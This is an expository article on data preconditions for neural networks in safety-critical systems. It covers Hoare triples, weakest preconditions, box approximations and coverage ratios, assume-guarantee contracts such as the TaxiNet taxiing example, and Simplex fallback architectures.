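# Data preconditions for deep neural networks and trust in safety-critical systems

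## Preconditions, postconditions and neural networks

A data precondition is a condition on a neural network's input under which a stated property of its output, called the postcondition, holds. For example, a network that advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft might advise a right turn (the postcondition) whenever the other aircraft is approaching from the left (the data precondition). Together, the two conditions make a claim that someone can prove or refute. Engineers now put neural networks into cars, aircraft and medical systems, where a wrong output can injure people, and some researchers hold that nobody has good grounds for trusting the networks there without written preconditions.

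### Contracts for ordinary programs

The idea took its lasting form in 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules for proving properties of programs. He observed that the results of a program often depend on the values its variables have before it starts. So he wrote three things together: an assertion about the values beforehand, the program, and an assertion about the values afterwards. The usual notation today is

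{P} program {Q}

and people call it a Hoare triple. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program, and used the letter Q for it.) The triple means that if P is true when the program starts, Q is true when it finishes. Where a program needs nothing in particular from its inputs, P is simply "true", a condition that every input meets.

The words "when it finishes" mean that a triple covers only runs that end. Hoare's worked example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y until less than y remains. He proves, with no precondition, that y times the quotient plus the remainder equals x. The triple is true even when y is 0 and the subtraction never ends.

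Two of Hoare's rules come up repeatedly in work on neural networks. The first is that a proof for a precondition P also holds for any stricter precondition, so a routine that works for all non-negative numbers works for the numbers from 1 to 10. The second is that two programs run in sequence give the result proved for the second program if the first program's precondition holds and its proved postcondition is the precondition of the second. The two proofs cannot be joined without a precondition for the second program.

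Some twenty years later, Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, used the triple to divide responsibility between programmers, on the model of a commercial contract. In his example, a courier in Paris agrees to deliver a package within four hours, and the customer agrees to pay 100 francs and to hand over nothing heavier than 5 kilograms or longer than 2 metres in any dimension. In software, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine.

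The square root makes a good everyday case, and Eiffel Software's *Design by Contract and Assertions*, part of the documentation for the programming language that Meyer built around the idea, uses it. The precondition is that the argument is not negative. The postcondition is that the result, multiplied by itself, gives back the argument, apart from a small rounding error:

{x ≥ 0} r ← sqrt(x) {r × r ≈ x}

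Suppose a program calls this routine with −4 and then crashes. P was false, so the bug is in the calling code, because Meyer's scheme requires nothing of a routine whose precondition is false. Now suppose the program calls the routine with 9 and gets 4. P was true but Q is false, so the bug is in the routine.

Meyer treats a missing precondition as "true". This is the most demanding precondition for the routine's author, because the routine must then meet its postcondition on every input. A missing postcondition also counts as "true", so any result satisfies it. A contract with neither condition is one that every component fulfils, so a user can conclude nothing about a component from it.

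A tutorial from Eiffel Software limits contracts to relations between two software modules, excluding those between software and a person or an external device. If a bank customer types in a negative deposit, no programmer has broken a contract, and an ordinary test in the code has to catch the mistake. The same applies to unsuitable input from a camera. When a network takes its input from a camera, software between the two has to act as the client, and its author can hardly write it without knowing the precondition P.

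### A network as a function

Once training is over, a neural network is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may be the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a handwritten digit, and the output ten scores, one for each digit. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, begins with a network so small that it has one number at each end:

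f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The inner part multiplies the input by a weight, here 2, and adds a constant. The outer part replaces any negative value with zero. This second operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is one of the most common "activation functions". Without activation functions, a network would only multiply and add. Larger networks arrange many such units in layers, and a network with many layers is called deep. Each unit takes all the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the activation function.

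Hoare's proviso that the program finishes is unnecessary for these networks because they contain no open-ended loops. Even recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, repeat their loop only once per word. Every input therefore produces an output, which makes proofs easier but is also part of the problem.

The weights come from examples. In 2018 Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote out the standard procedure. The developers collect m examples, each of them an input xᵢ with the output yᵢ that they want for it. They choose a loss function ℓ, which measures how far the network's output is from the wanted one, and they search for the weights w that make the following quantity as small as possible:

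L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w)

The sum runs over the m examples, and the last term penalises needlessly complicated weights. The formula includes only these m points, with no region of inputs and no condition to mark where the examples stop being a guide. Seshia and colleagues note that many theoretical guarantees about learned models assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. But this assumption is about the source of the inputs and does not classify individual inputs as good or bad.

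A programmer who writes a square-root routine runs into negative numbers as she works, because her method fails on them, and she has to decide how to handle them. A team that trains a neural network can collect data, train, measure accuracy on held-out examples and ship the product without anyone having to write the precondition P. Often the team would not know how to write it. Albarghouthi remarks that people use deep learning for translation or image recognition precisely because they cannot define those tasks mathematically. Seshia and colleagues think it is very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception.

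The finished network does not make up for the omission by failing in some visible way. A square-root routine can raise an error when it receives −4. The little network above returns 7 when x is 3 and 2,000,001 when x is a million, and it would do so even if every one of its training examples had lain between 0 and 5. Classifiers behave no differently. The last layer of a classifier usually applies the softmax function, which turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into the numbers

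exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

The softmax function turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so users can read them as probabilities. Albarghouthi imagines a classifier with three outputs, for a chair, a television and a couch. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A photograph of a horse also produces three scores, and the softmax again divides all the probability among chair, television and couch. Almost the only precondition that the software enforces by default is that the input has the right shape. For example, a list of 783 numbers will cause an error if the network expects 784.

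### What a verifier does

Verifying a network f means proving that for every input in a region P, the output lies in Q. In symbols, for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)). Albarghouthi writes this as {P} r ← f(x) {Q}, a notation based directly on the Hoare triple. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. Testing cannot replace this proof when the inputs are real numbers, because even a small region contains infinitely many of them.

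The one-number network shows how such a proof can go. Let P be that x lies between 0 and 3, and let Q be that the output is at most 7. If P holds, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 7, and the ReLU leaves these values unchanged because none of them is negative. These two steps prove that the output is at most 7 for every x in the region. If Q is changed to "at most 5", the proof fails because x = 3 gives an output of 7. This x is a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q.

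A verifier may also fail to reach an answer. Suppose two units in a network both compute x, for x between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only each unit's range misses that the two outputs are equal, and can establish only that their difference lies between −1 and 1. If Q requires the output to be below 0.5, this verifier produces neither a proof nor a counterexample. Albarghouthi distinguishes approximate methods like this one, which push a whole set of inputs through the layers, from complete methods, which translate the network and the property into constraints and solve them. Complete methods can settle such cases in principle, but they may run out of time on a large network.

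In all of this, the person who runs the verifier supplies P. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, describe it as a predetermined set of inputs, and call a network buggy if it maps any part of that set outside the desired outputs. Whether a network counts as buggy therefore depends on P. For example, if the postcondition is "at most 5", the one-number network is buggy when P is the range from 0 to 3 and correct when P is the range from 0 to 2.

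Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its operating environment and a specification of the property to be verified, and that "verification is most meaningful when performed with high-quality formal specifications". Neural network verification was then young and growing fast, but they found surprisingly little written about what such specifications should be. Three years later, Albarghouthi counted himself among those in the field who think specification is harder than verification.

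Liu, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks*, a paper for the software-testing conference ISSTA, apply the complaint to the input side of the specification. They write that the credibility of neural network components in safety-critical systems is "uncertain due to the absence of formal specifications for their data preconditions", where "formal" means exact enough for a program to check. They regard such preconditions as essential for trustworthy postconditions. They add that earlier verification mostly checked whether a property holds throughout a small region chosen beforehand and, when it did not, left open which part of the region was still good. Uncertain credibility is not necessarily low, since a network without a written precondition might meet its postcondition on every input it will ever receive, but its users have no reason to say so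 in advance. The paper assumes this link between preconditions and credibility and does not test it. The experiments measure how much of the good input space the tool PreBoxes can recover, not whether a component with a precondition fails less often or whether anyone has better reason to rely on it.

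## Exact, sufficient and necessary preconditions

One postcondition can have many preconditions. The one-number network's output is at most 7 for every x from 0 to 3, and therefore also for every x from 0 to 1, or for x = 2 alone. Whoever writes the precondition has to choose one, and that choice determines which inputs the network's users will reject.

### The weakest precondition

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, picked out the most generous choice. He noted that Hoare had worked with sufficient preconditions, which ensure that a program will not produce a wrong result. A sufficient condition may still exclude starting values that would have worked. Dijkstra wanted conditions that were "necessary and sufficient". For a program S and a postcondition R, he wrote

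wp(S, R)

for the condition that is true of exactly those starting states from which S is guaranteed to finish with R true. He called it the weakest precondition, since a condition is weaker the more cases satisfy it.

Dijkstra finds the weakest precondition of an assignment by substitution. Suppose the program is the single instruction m := x, and the postcondition is that m is the larger of x and y. Replacing m with x in the postcondition gives the requirement that x is the larger of x and y, which means x ≥ y. The instruction therefore gives the right answer exactly when x ≥ y.

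Running a neural network amounts to one large assignment, y := f(x). Substituting f(x) for y in a postcondition Q(y) leaves Q(f(x)), so the weakest precondition is the set

{x : f(x) satisfies Q}

which mathematicians call the preimage of Q under f. Dijkstra's demand that the program finish adds nothing, because these networks always do. Weakest precondition, exact precondition and preimage are thus three names for one set, although the developers of DeepInfer, a tool that infers preconditions without proving them, use "weakest precondition" more loosely.

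In practice, people compute the set only within a bounded part of the input space. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) illustrates why with an imaginary network that predicts a patient's risk of cancer from her age and the percentage of her close relatives who have died of it. The network would also return a figure for a patient aged 1,000 with 110% of her relatives dead, but that figure has no use. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the part of the preimage inside the chosen bounds the restricted preimage.

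### An example with two inputs

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 2:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let the postcondition be f ≥ 2. Both inputs are nonnegative, so x₁ + x₂ is too, and the first ReLU leaves the sum unchanged. The effect of the second ReLU depends on which input is larger.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU also changes nothing, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The output is at least 2 exactly when x₂ ≥ 1.
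- If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, and f = x₁ + x₂. The output is at least 2 exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.

A single condition covers both cases:

x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2

When x₁ is the larger input, x₂ ≥ 1 already forces the sum to be at least 2. When x₂ is larger, a sum of at least 2 already forces x₂ above 1. On a plot with x₁ running across and x₂ running up, this exact precondition is a four-sided region with corners at (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). At height x₂ it stretches from 2 − x₂ to 2, a width of x₂, so its area is

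∫₁² x₂ dx₂ = 1.5

The whole input square has an area of 4, so the network meets the postcondition on 37.5% of it.

The same method works for larger ReLU networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur split the input space into pieces on which the network is linear, find the inputs in each piece that satisfy the postcondition, and combine the results. If the postcondition has flat sides, the exact precondition is a finite union of polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat sides. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, so computing the exact precondition soon becomes impractical. Most methods therefore compute an approximation, which can either leave out inputs that satisfy the postcondition or include inputs that violate it.

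### Too strict or too lenient

A sufficient precondition is any subset of the exact one. Every input in it meets the postcondition, but some inputs outside it may too.

Boxes are a popular shape for sufficient preconditions, and Liu and colleagues chose them for PreBoxes partly because they are easy to read. In the two-input example, the output never falls when either input rises, so a box is sufficient whenever the output at its lower left corner meets the postcondition. If that corner is (a, c), then c must be at least 1 and a at least 2 − c. The box can extend up to (2, 2), so its area is at most c(2 − c), which is greatest at c = 1. The largest sufficient box is therefore [1, 2] × [1, 2], where both inputs lie between 1 and 2. Its area is 1 and that of the exact precondition is 1.5, so its coverage ratio, the share of the exact precondition that it captures, is 67%.

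This box needlessly excludes some inputs, such as (0.6, 1.8), which gives an acceptable output of 2.4. A second box, [0.5, 1] × [1.5, 2], includes this input and raises the coverage ratio to 83%. Two more boxes fitted into the remaining corners raise it to 92%. Each further round adds twice as many boxes as the last and halves the gap, but no finite number of boxes can completely fill the space along the sloping edge. The PREMAP tool of Zhang and colleagues allows shapes with sloping sides, and one such shape would be enough here.

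A necessary precondition is any superset of the exact precondition, so every good input satisfies it, but some bad ones may too. In the example, the smallest box that contains the exact precondition is [0, 2] × [1, 2]. It includes (0, 1), where the output is only 1, and such bad inputs make up a quarter of the box. This error is unsafe acceptance, because a user who takes the box for a guarantee will rely on outputs that violate the required property.

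A necessary precondition proves that the inputs it excludes will fail the postcondition. For example, if x₂ is below 1, the output is below 2 whatever x₁ is. In *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013) use this property for ordinary programs, where a program will always go wrong if its caller violates a necessary precondition. They argue that sufficient preconditions impose "too large a burden on callers" and do not suit automatic analysis. Their slides for the same work also list ruling out good runs among the drawbacks of sufficient preconditions.

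Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, prefer sufficient preconditions as a basis for guarantees, because every input inside one meets the postcondition. They disagree with Cousot and colleagues mostly because the settings differ. A programming tool that warns about harmless calls wastes programmers' time, and they may stop reading its warnings. In an aircraft, accepting an unsafe input can give the pilot a bad advisory. Rejecting a safe input can also do harm there, because something else must then take over, and it may be worse than the network.

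Sufficient and necessary preconditions together sort the inputs into certified good, certified bad and undecided. In the example, the two sufficient boxes certify an area of 1.25 as good, and the necessary box certifies an area of 2 as bad. The remaining area of 0.75 is undecided, although 0.25 of it is good and 0.5 is bad. Björklund and colleagues apply both kinds of precondition to a small network that flags unfamiliar inputs, and obtain certified outliers, certified non-outliers and an undecided remainder.

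For ordinary programs, Seghir and Kroening (2013) try to classify every starting state as safe or unsafe. They over-approximate both sets, then tighten the approximations until they no longer overlap. The resulting precondition is exact, so a call that violates it never raises a false alarm.

### Changing the postcondition

All of these regions correspond to the postcondition f ≥ 2. The example network always outputs the smaller of 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂, so the exact precondition for other thresholds is easy to work out.

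| Postcondition | Exact precondition | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | every input | 100% |
| f ≥ 1 | x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 72% |
| f ≥ 2 | x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 | 37.5% |
| f ≥ 3 | x₂ ≥ 1.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 | 9% |
| f ≥ 4 | only the point (2, 2) | 0% |
| f ≥ 5 | no input | 0% |

The network's weights are the same in every row, so a phrase such as "the network's precondition" is incomplete without a postcondition. The box [1, 2] × [1, 2] is sufficient for f ≥ 2 but not for f ≥ 3, because its corner (1, 1) gives an output of 2.

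Dijkstra's general laws for weakest preconditions explain the pattern, although his work did not cover neural networks. If one postcondition implies another, its weakest precondition implies the other's, so a stricter postcondition never holds on more inputs. The weakest precondition for two postconditions together consists of the inputs that satisfy both weakest preconditions. For example, the output is between 2 and 3 on the region where f ≥ 2 minus the part where f > 3, which leaves an area of 1.125.

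The last row of the table illustrates what Dijkstra called the "Law of the Excluded Miracle". If no output can satisfy the postcondition, no input can lead to one that does, so the weakest precondition is empty.

### Empty preconditions and misleading coverage

An empty exact precondition shows that no input satisfies the postcondition. An empty sufficient precondition shows nothing about the network, because the empty set is a subset of every set and so is sufficient for any postcondition. "For every input in the empty set, f ≥ 2" and "for every input in the empty set, f < 2" are both true, since no input could refute either. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the empty set the strongest precondition but add that it is "not particularly useful". A precondition that contains a single tested input is hardly more useful. The whole input square is a necessary precondition for any postcondition, although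 it rules out no inputs.

A proof that a precondition is sufficient must therefore come with a measure of the precondition's size, usually the coverage ratio. Liu and colleagues estimate this ratio by drawing random points from the input domain and dividing the number inside the computed precondition by the number whose outputs meet the postcondition. Of 10,000 points spread evenly over the example's square, about 2,500 lie in the largest sufficient box and about 3,750 give an output of at least 2, so the ratio is again 67%.

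This calculation weights all parts of the input space equally. Suppose that nine out of ten good inputs in use lie close to (0.2, 1.9), where the network's output is 2.1, which is acceptable. Both sufficient boxes exclude this point, so a precondition with a coverage ratio of 83% would reject nine out of ten good inputs.

The opposite mistake is possible when there are many features. A box that spans 95% of the range of each feature fills 90% of a two-dimensional space, but only about 3 parts in a billion billion (0.95^784) of the space of 784-pixel pictures. Its coverage score would be almost zero even if the network were right on every possible picture.

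Some tools report the share of bad inputs instead. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate as the fraction of inputs meeting the precondition for which the desired property fails. For a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, each given to two decimal places, they count 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%. They say the rate can also be read as the probability of a violation, and illustrate this by drawing inputs uniformly at random. Sensors do not deliver inputs uniformly at random, so a network with a violation rate of 1% could fail on most of the inputs it receives in a day, or on none.

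Björklund and colleagues offer a remedy. Their tool can give each sampled point x a weight w(x) that reflects how likely or how important it is. The coverage ratio then becomes

Σ w(x) over sampled points in the precondition / Σ w(x) over sampled points that meet the postcondition

For the inputs near (0.2, 1.9), the weighted ratio would be at most 10%. The weights are meant to favour realistic changes to a photograph. In a dark picture of a traffic sign, for example, a patch about as dark as its surroundings counts for more than a bright one.

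The proof that the precondition is sufficient does not depend on the weights, but the accuracy of the coverage figure depends on the assumptions behind them and on having enough sampled points in the regions that matter. When Björklund and colleagues tested a network that predicts high incomes, the input limits set by earlier researchers were so loose that few uniformly drawn points resembled real people. The team had to narrow the limits to get usable estimates.

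### What the network does and what it ought to handle

Every exact precondition in the table comes from the trained network, so it describes the network's behaviour, good or bad. By definition, every network meets its postcondition on its own exact precondition, even one that is badly trained or has random weights. Satisfying a specification that uses this precondition is therefore no evidence that the network is good.

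A test needs a second region that does not depend on the network. This region, the required precondition, is the range of inputs that the designers need the network to handle. Suppose that the rest of the system needs f ≥ 2 whenever x₂ is at least 1. The required precondition is then the box [0, 2] × [1, 2], and the network passes if this box lies inside the exact precondition. The network fails because (0, 1) is in the box but outside the exact precondition. The designers can retrain the network, let another component handle the failing corner, or establish that the system never produces such inputs. If the system needs only [1, 2] × [1, 2], the same network passes.

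When a network meets a requirement on only part of an input region, a derived precondition can still be used to measure how large that part is. Zhang and colleagues define a property by an input region, a set of acceptable outputs, and a proportion p. The property holds if at least the proportion p of the region leads to acceptable outputs. In the example, the network meets f ≥ 2 on 75% of the required box [0, 2] × [1, 2], and the two sufficient boxes alone are enough to prove at least 62.5%. This proportion differs from coverage ratio, which compares a computed precondition with the exact one and so mainly measures how well the tool that computed it performed. A tool could reach 100% coverage for f ≥ 3 even if the network met f ≥ 3 on only 9% of the square, as it does here.

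Liu and colleagues propose to compute preconditions for several trained networks before deployment and choose one that matches the design specification. This works only if the specification exists, because designers can use the derived preconditions to find which of two networks satisfies a postcondition on more inputs, but not to determine which inputs matter.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, shows the gap between the two preconditions. Its network chooses among five advisories. Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed every input except the position of the other aircraft, computed the exact precondition of each advisory and coloured it in on a map. Most of the map looked reasonable, but the exact precondition for "weak left" included a band behind and to the left of the pilot's own aircraft, where a left turn would take the pilot towards the other aircraft. The computation had described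 the network correctly, so the fault was in the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised the fault because they had their own idea of what a collision-avoidance system should do, and they then changed some of the network's weights to correct it.

### Stated output and correct output

A precondition proved for a classifier can also be mistaken for a guarantee that the classifier is correct. The postcondition of the square-root routine, r × r ≈ x, defines a correct answer because it relates the result r to the argument x. The postcondition "the output is label A" refers only to the output. Liu and colleagues use ten properties of this kind in their experiments, of the form "the network will predict label i". A proved precondition for such a property identifies inputs that the network will label A, but the proof doesn't show that those inputs really are A. If the names of two labels in an accurate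 classifier are swapped, the classifier becomes wrong about both classes, yet every precondition proved for one label becomes an equally valid precondition for the other.

Even specialists can confuse what a network predicts with what is true. Sotoudeh and Thakur imagine a network that predicts whether an insect could survive at a given spot. They ask which areas the network predicts to be habitable and compute the exact preconditions, but then describe the results as "the set of all habitable and uninhabitable points". They have computed the set of points that the network classifies as habitable or uninhabitable. The "certified non-outliers" of Björklund and colleagues need the same care, because the proof concerns how the network will classify a point, and the network may have learned a poor criterion for what counts as unfamiliar.

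To prove correctness, one needs an independent description of the inputs for which A is the right answer. Zhang and colleagues have one in their parking example, where a network with two hidden layers assigns each point of a two-by-two square to one of four parking lots. Lot 1 is defined as the quarter in which both coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The exact precondition for "the output is lot 1" is the region the network assigns to that lot, and one can compare this region with the defined quarter. They ask whether the network assigns at least 90% of that quarter to lot 1.

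A network that answered "lot 1" everywhere would score 100% on this question and still be wrong on three quarters of the square. A full proof of correctness has to show that the network assigns every point in the true lot 1 to lot 1, and no points from the other three lots. Both parts require knowing where the lots are. Nobody has a comparable formula for photographs of pedestrians, so a proof of correctness there can cover only the inputs that people have labelled or described by other means.

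## Why a guarantee needs a precondition that can be checked

A verifier can prove that the two-input network's output is at least 2 everywhere in the box [1, 2] × [1, 2]. Once the network is in use, its inputs come from a sensor, which may send (1.4, 1.7), inside the box, or (0, 1), outside it. The proof covers only inputs in the box, so an engineer relying on it needs to check whether each input is inside, which takes four comparisons. She would have no such simple test if the inputs were camera images and the condition were "the road is clearly visible".

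### The argument in steps

Liu and colleagues assume that a network's credibility depends on formal data preconditions. The argument for this assumption has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A verified property of a network has the form "if the input meets P, the output meets Q".
2. Such a property implies nothing about the output for an input outside P.
3. In use, nobody knows that the inputs meet P unless someone has stated P in terms that allow a check.
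4. People should trust a component to the extent that they have evidence that Q holds in use.
5. So without a checkable P, the proof does not support trust in the deployed component.

A check can take several forms. A program can test every input as it arrives. An engineer can prove that the upstream component sends only inputs that meet P. An operator can control the surroundings, for example by lighting a factory hall so that a camera never operates in the dark. Each of these requires P to be precise enough to determine whether a given input meets it.

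The word "knows" in premise 3 makes the argument look all-or-nothing, but it also works with probabilities. Every input that meets P gives an output that meets Q, so

Pr(output meets Q) ≥ Pr(input meets P)

If 90% of the inputs in use meet P, at least 90% of the outputs meet Q. To estimate that first figure, someone has to check which inputs in a sample meet P. People could do this by hand afterwards, so this weaker use of a proof needs a P that a person can check, but not one that a program can check in real time.

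A company that calls its network "formally verified" but cannot tell its customers when P holds has given them no extra reason to rely on the outputs. The component may still be safe, and test results and years of service without an incident count for as much as they did before. Whether that evidence can be enough by itself depends on how closely the inputs in use resemble the tested ones.

### From a proof to a running system

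Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the step from proof to use into a general rule. It concerns cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which someone has established for a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a claim about the real system that observation could refute. An assumption connects the two:

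abstract guarantee true of (m, x), and assumption true of (w, e, m, x) ⇒ operational guarantee true of (w, e)

Here m is the model, x is the material that went into its design (such as the training data), w is the real system and e is the environment it works in. For the two-input network, the abstract guarantee is the theorem about the box. The assumption is that the sensor's readings stay in the box and that the program on board computes the function the verifier analysed. If both hold, the output in service will be at least 2. The assumption includes more than P because an input can meet P and still give a bad output if a supplier has changed the weights since the proof.

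Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out to be false, so they exclude statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". A falsifiable assumption may still be hard to apply to a single input. One of their examples is that the observations in service follow the same distribution as the training data. A statistical test over thousands of inputs can refute this, but it cannot show whether the network will handle the next image correctly.

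They also surveyed how often researchers state their assumptions. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, for a total of 637. Half of these tags concern the abstract model and how faithfully it represents the real system. Sensing and perception together account for 8.5%, and the properties and architecture of neural networks for about 4%. When they tried to write the assumptions in formal notation, only 1.7% of the 2,299 elements they needed referred to a learned component. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting it than of those supporting feasibility or performance.

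A few of the papers specify their inputs exactly. Li and colleagues single out a safety proof by Yang and Ozay, which assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A program can check this condition by counting the missing measurements.

The low counts are consistent with premise 3 being a real problem, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Li and colleagues tagged the assumptions by hand, and they warn that the broad "abstraction" tag may have absorbed some that belonged under perception or neural networks. They also think that choosing papers with explicit guarantees left perception and deployment studies under-represented. Page limits may have led researchers to leave assumptions out. A share of 4% would be alarming if most of the 104 papers relied on a neural network, but not if few did. The survey covers published research, so it cannot show how often engineers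 write preconditions for the systems they deploy.

### Contracts between components

When a network receives its inputs from another component, P becomes a requirement on that component's outputs. As in Hoare's rule for two programs in sequence, the upstream component's guarantee must imply the downstream component's assumption. Suppose a camera driver guarantees images with an average brightness between 0.3 and 0.8, and a proof about the network assumes a brightness between 0.2 and 0.9. The guarantee implies the assumption, so nobody has to check the brightness while the car is moving. If the proof assumed a brightness of at least 0.4, the driver could meet its guarantee with an image at 0.35, which the proof would not cover.

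Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want engineers to write contracts of this kind wherever a neural network passes information to conventional software. In their scheme, a pedestrian detector would report its label, its uncertainty, and the operating conditions in which the prediction should be reliable, or report "unknown" if its assumptions failed. They add that a contract is not itself a guarantee, since someone still has to show that the component satisfies it.

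In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derived a contract for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

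They left the network out of the analysis. On one side they put the controller and the motion of the aircraft, M₁, and on the other the camera and the network, M₂. They write ⟨A, M, S⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies A also satisfies the safety property S. The rule for joining the two sides is then

⟨A, M₁, S⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, M₁ together with M₂, S⟩

A program computed the weakest assumption, A, from a model of M₁. Every safe choice of camera and network satisfies A. This assumption resembles Dijkstra's weakest precondition, except that it applies to whole sequences of estimates.

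Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centre line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right. In the model, going straight would take it off the taxiway, so the controller has to turn left. The assumption permits three estimates here: the correct one and two wrong ones, which place the aircraft on the right but pointing ahead, or near the centre but pointing right. All three make the controller turn left.

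A restricts the estimates that the network passes to the controller, so it is a precondition for the controller and a postcondition for the network. It does not specify which images lead to acceptable estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that M₂ satisfies A, because the network is complex and the camera and its surroundings are difficult to model. They propose using A as a run-time monitor instead.

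The monitor cannot compare an estimate with the aircraft's true position, because the aircraft relies on the network to find that position. The researchers therefore computed a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. Checking it takes little computation, because it has only 7 states when the taxiway is divided into three strips, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 strips, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709. But when the researchers used the network's performance on 11,108 pictures to calculate the probability that it would violate the assumption, that probability approached 1 as the period of operation grew longer.

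The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft. In the model, an aircraft that starts centred and straight and is only ever told to go straight never leaves the centre line. The monitor therefore accepts a network that reports "centred and straight" for every picture. In a crosswind, a real aircraft could drift off the taxiway without the monitor detecting a problem.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, replace yes-or-no contracts with probabilities. They divide the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, into situations such as "fog at dawn or dusk". The assumption becomes a probability for each situation, and the guarantee becomes the probability that the component behaves correctly in it. The overall figure is a weighted average:

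Pr(correct) = Σ Pr(situation) × Pr(correct in that situation)

Their method also tracks how much evidence supports each probability. They tried it on an object detector and a set of 10,000 road images. The detector found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in them, or 65.3%. It found 65% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The method estimates a 25% success rate for that last condition, slightly above 5 in 22 because it starts from a neutral prior worth two observations. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%.

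The figure of 65.3% depends on an unstated precondition, that the mix of situations in use matches the mix in the images. For a car that drove half the time in clear daylight and half in fog at dawn, the same estimates give an expected rate of only 45%. Stating the situations makes this dependence visible, but a situation is a coarse precondition, and the system has to recognise which one it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately counted some clear-day results as foggy ones, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The method also gives no warning about situations that nobody listed. In principle, one component's guarantee could serve as evidence that the next component's assumption holds, but Herd and colleagues tested only one component and left joining contracts to future work.

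### When the check fails

A run-time check protects people only if the system has a fallback when an input fails the check. A common arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one such backup in Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep aircraft from flying into the ground.

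*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. A data precondition would supply a simple rule: use the network while its inputs meet P, and the backup otherwise. But switching only after an input fails P may be too late if the backup needs time to act. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) therefore calculates which states the system could reach within a short time, and starts the fail-safe before the system leaves the region the proof covers.

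Even when nearly all inputs meet the precondition, the few that fail can trigger the backup often. Suppose a network receives 20 inputs a second and 99.9% of them meet P. One input in 1,000 then fails the check, which averages one failure every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour.

| Inputs that meet P | Average time between failed checks |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5 seconds |
| 99.9% | 50 seconds |
| 99.99% | 8 minutes |
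| 99.999% | 83 minutes |
| 99.9999% | 14 hours |

The consequences of a failure depend on the backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design for self-driving cars, Perception Simplex, whose only override is a full stop. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that stopped every 50 seconds would travel about 700 metres between stops. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). At the same failure rate, the network would on average be out of service within the first minute. The version proposed in that paper hands control back to the network and retrains it after a failure.

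The average also leaves out how the failures cluster. Consecutive camera images resemble each other, so failures tend to come in runs. If the 0.1% of inputs that fail all came from one hour of fog in every 1,000 hours of driving, the backup would take over once in 1,000 hours, which a driver might accept.

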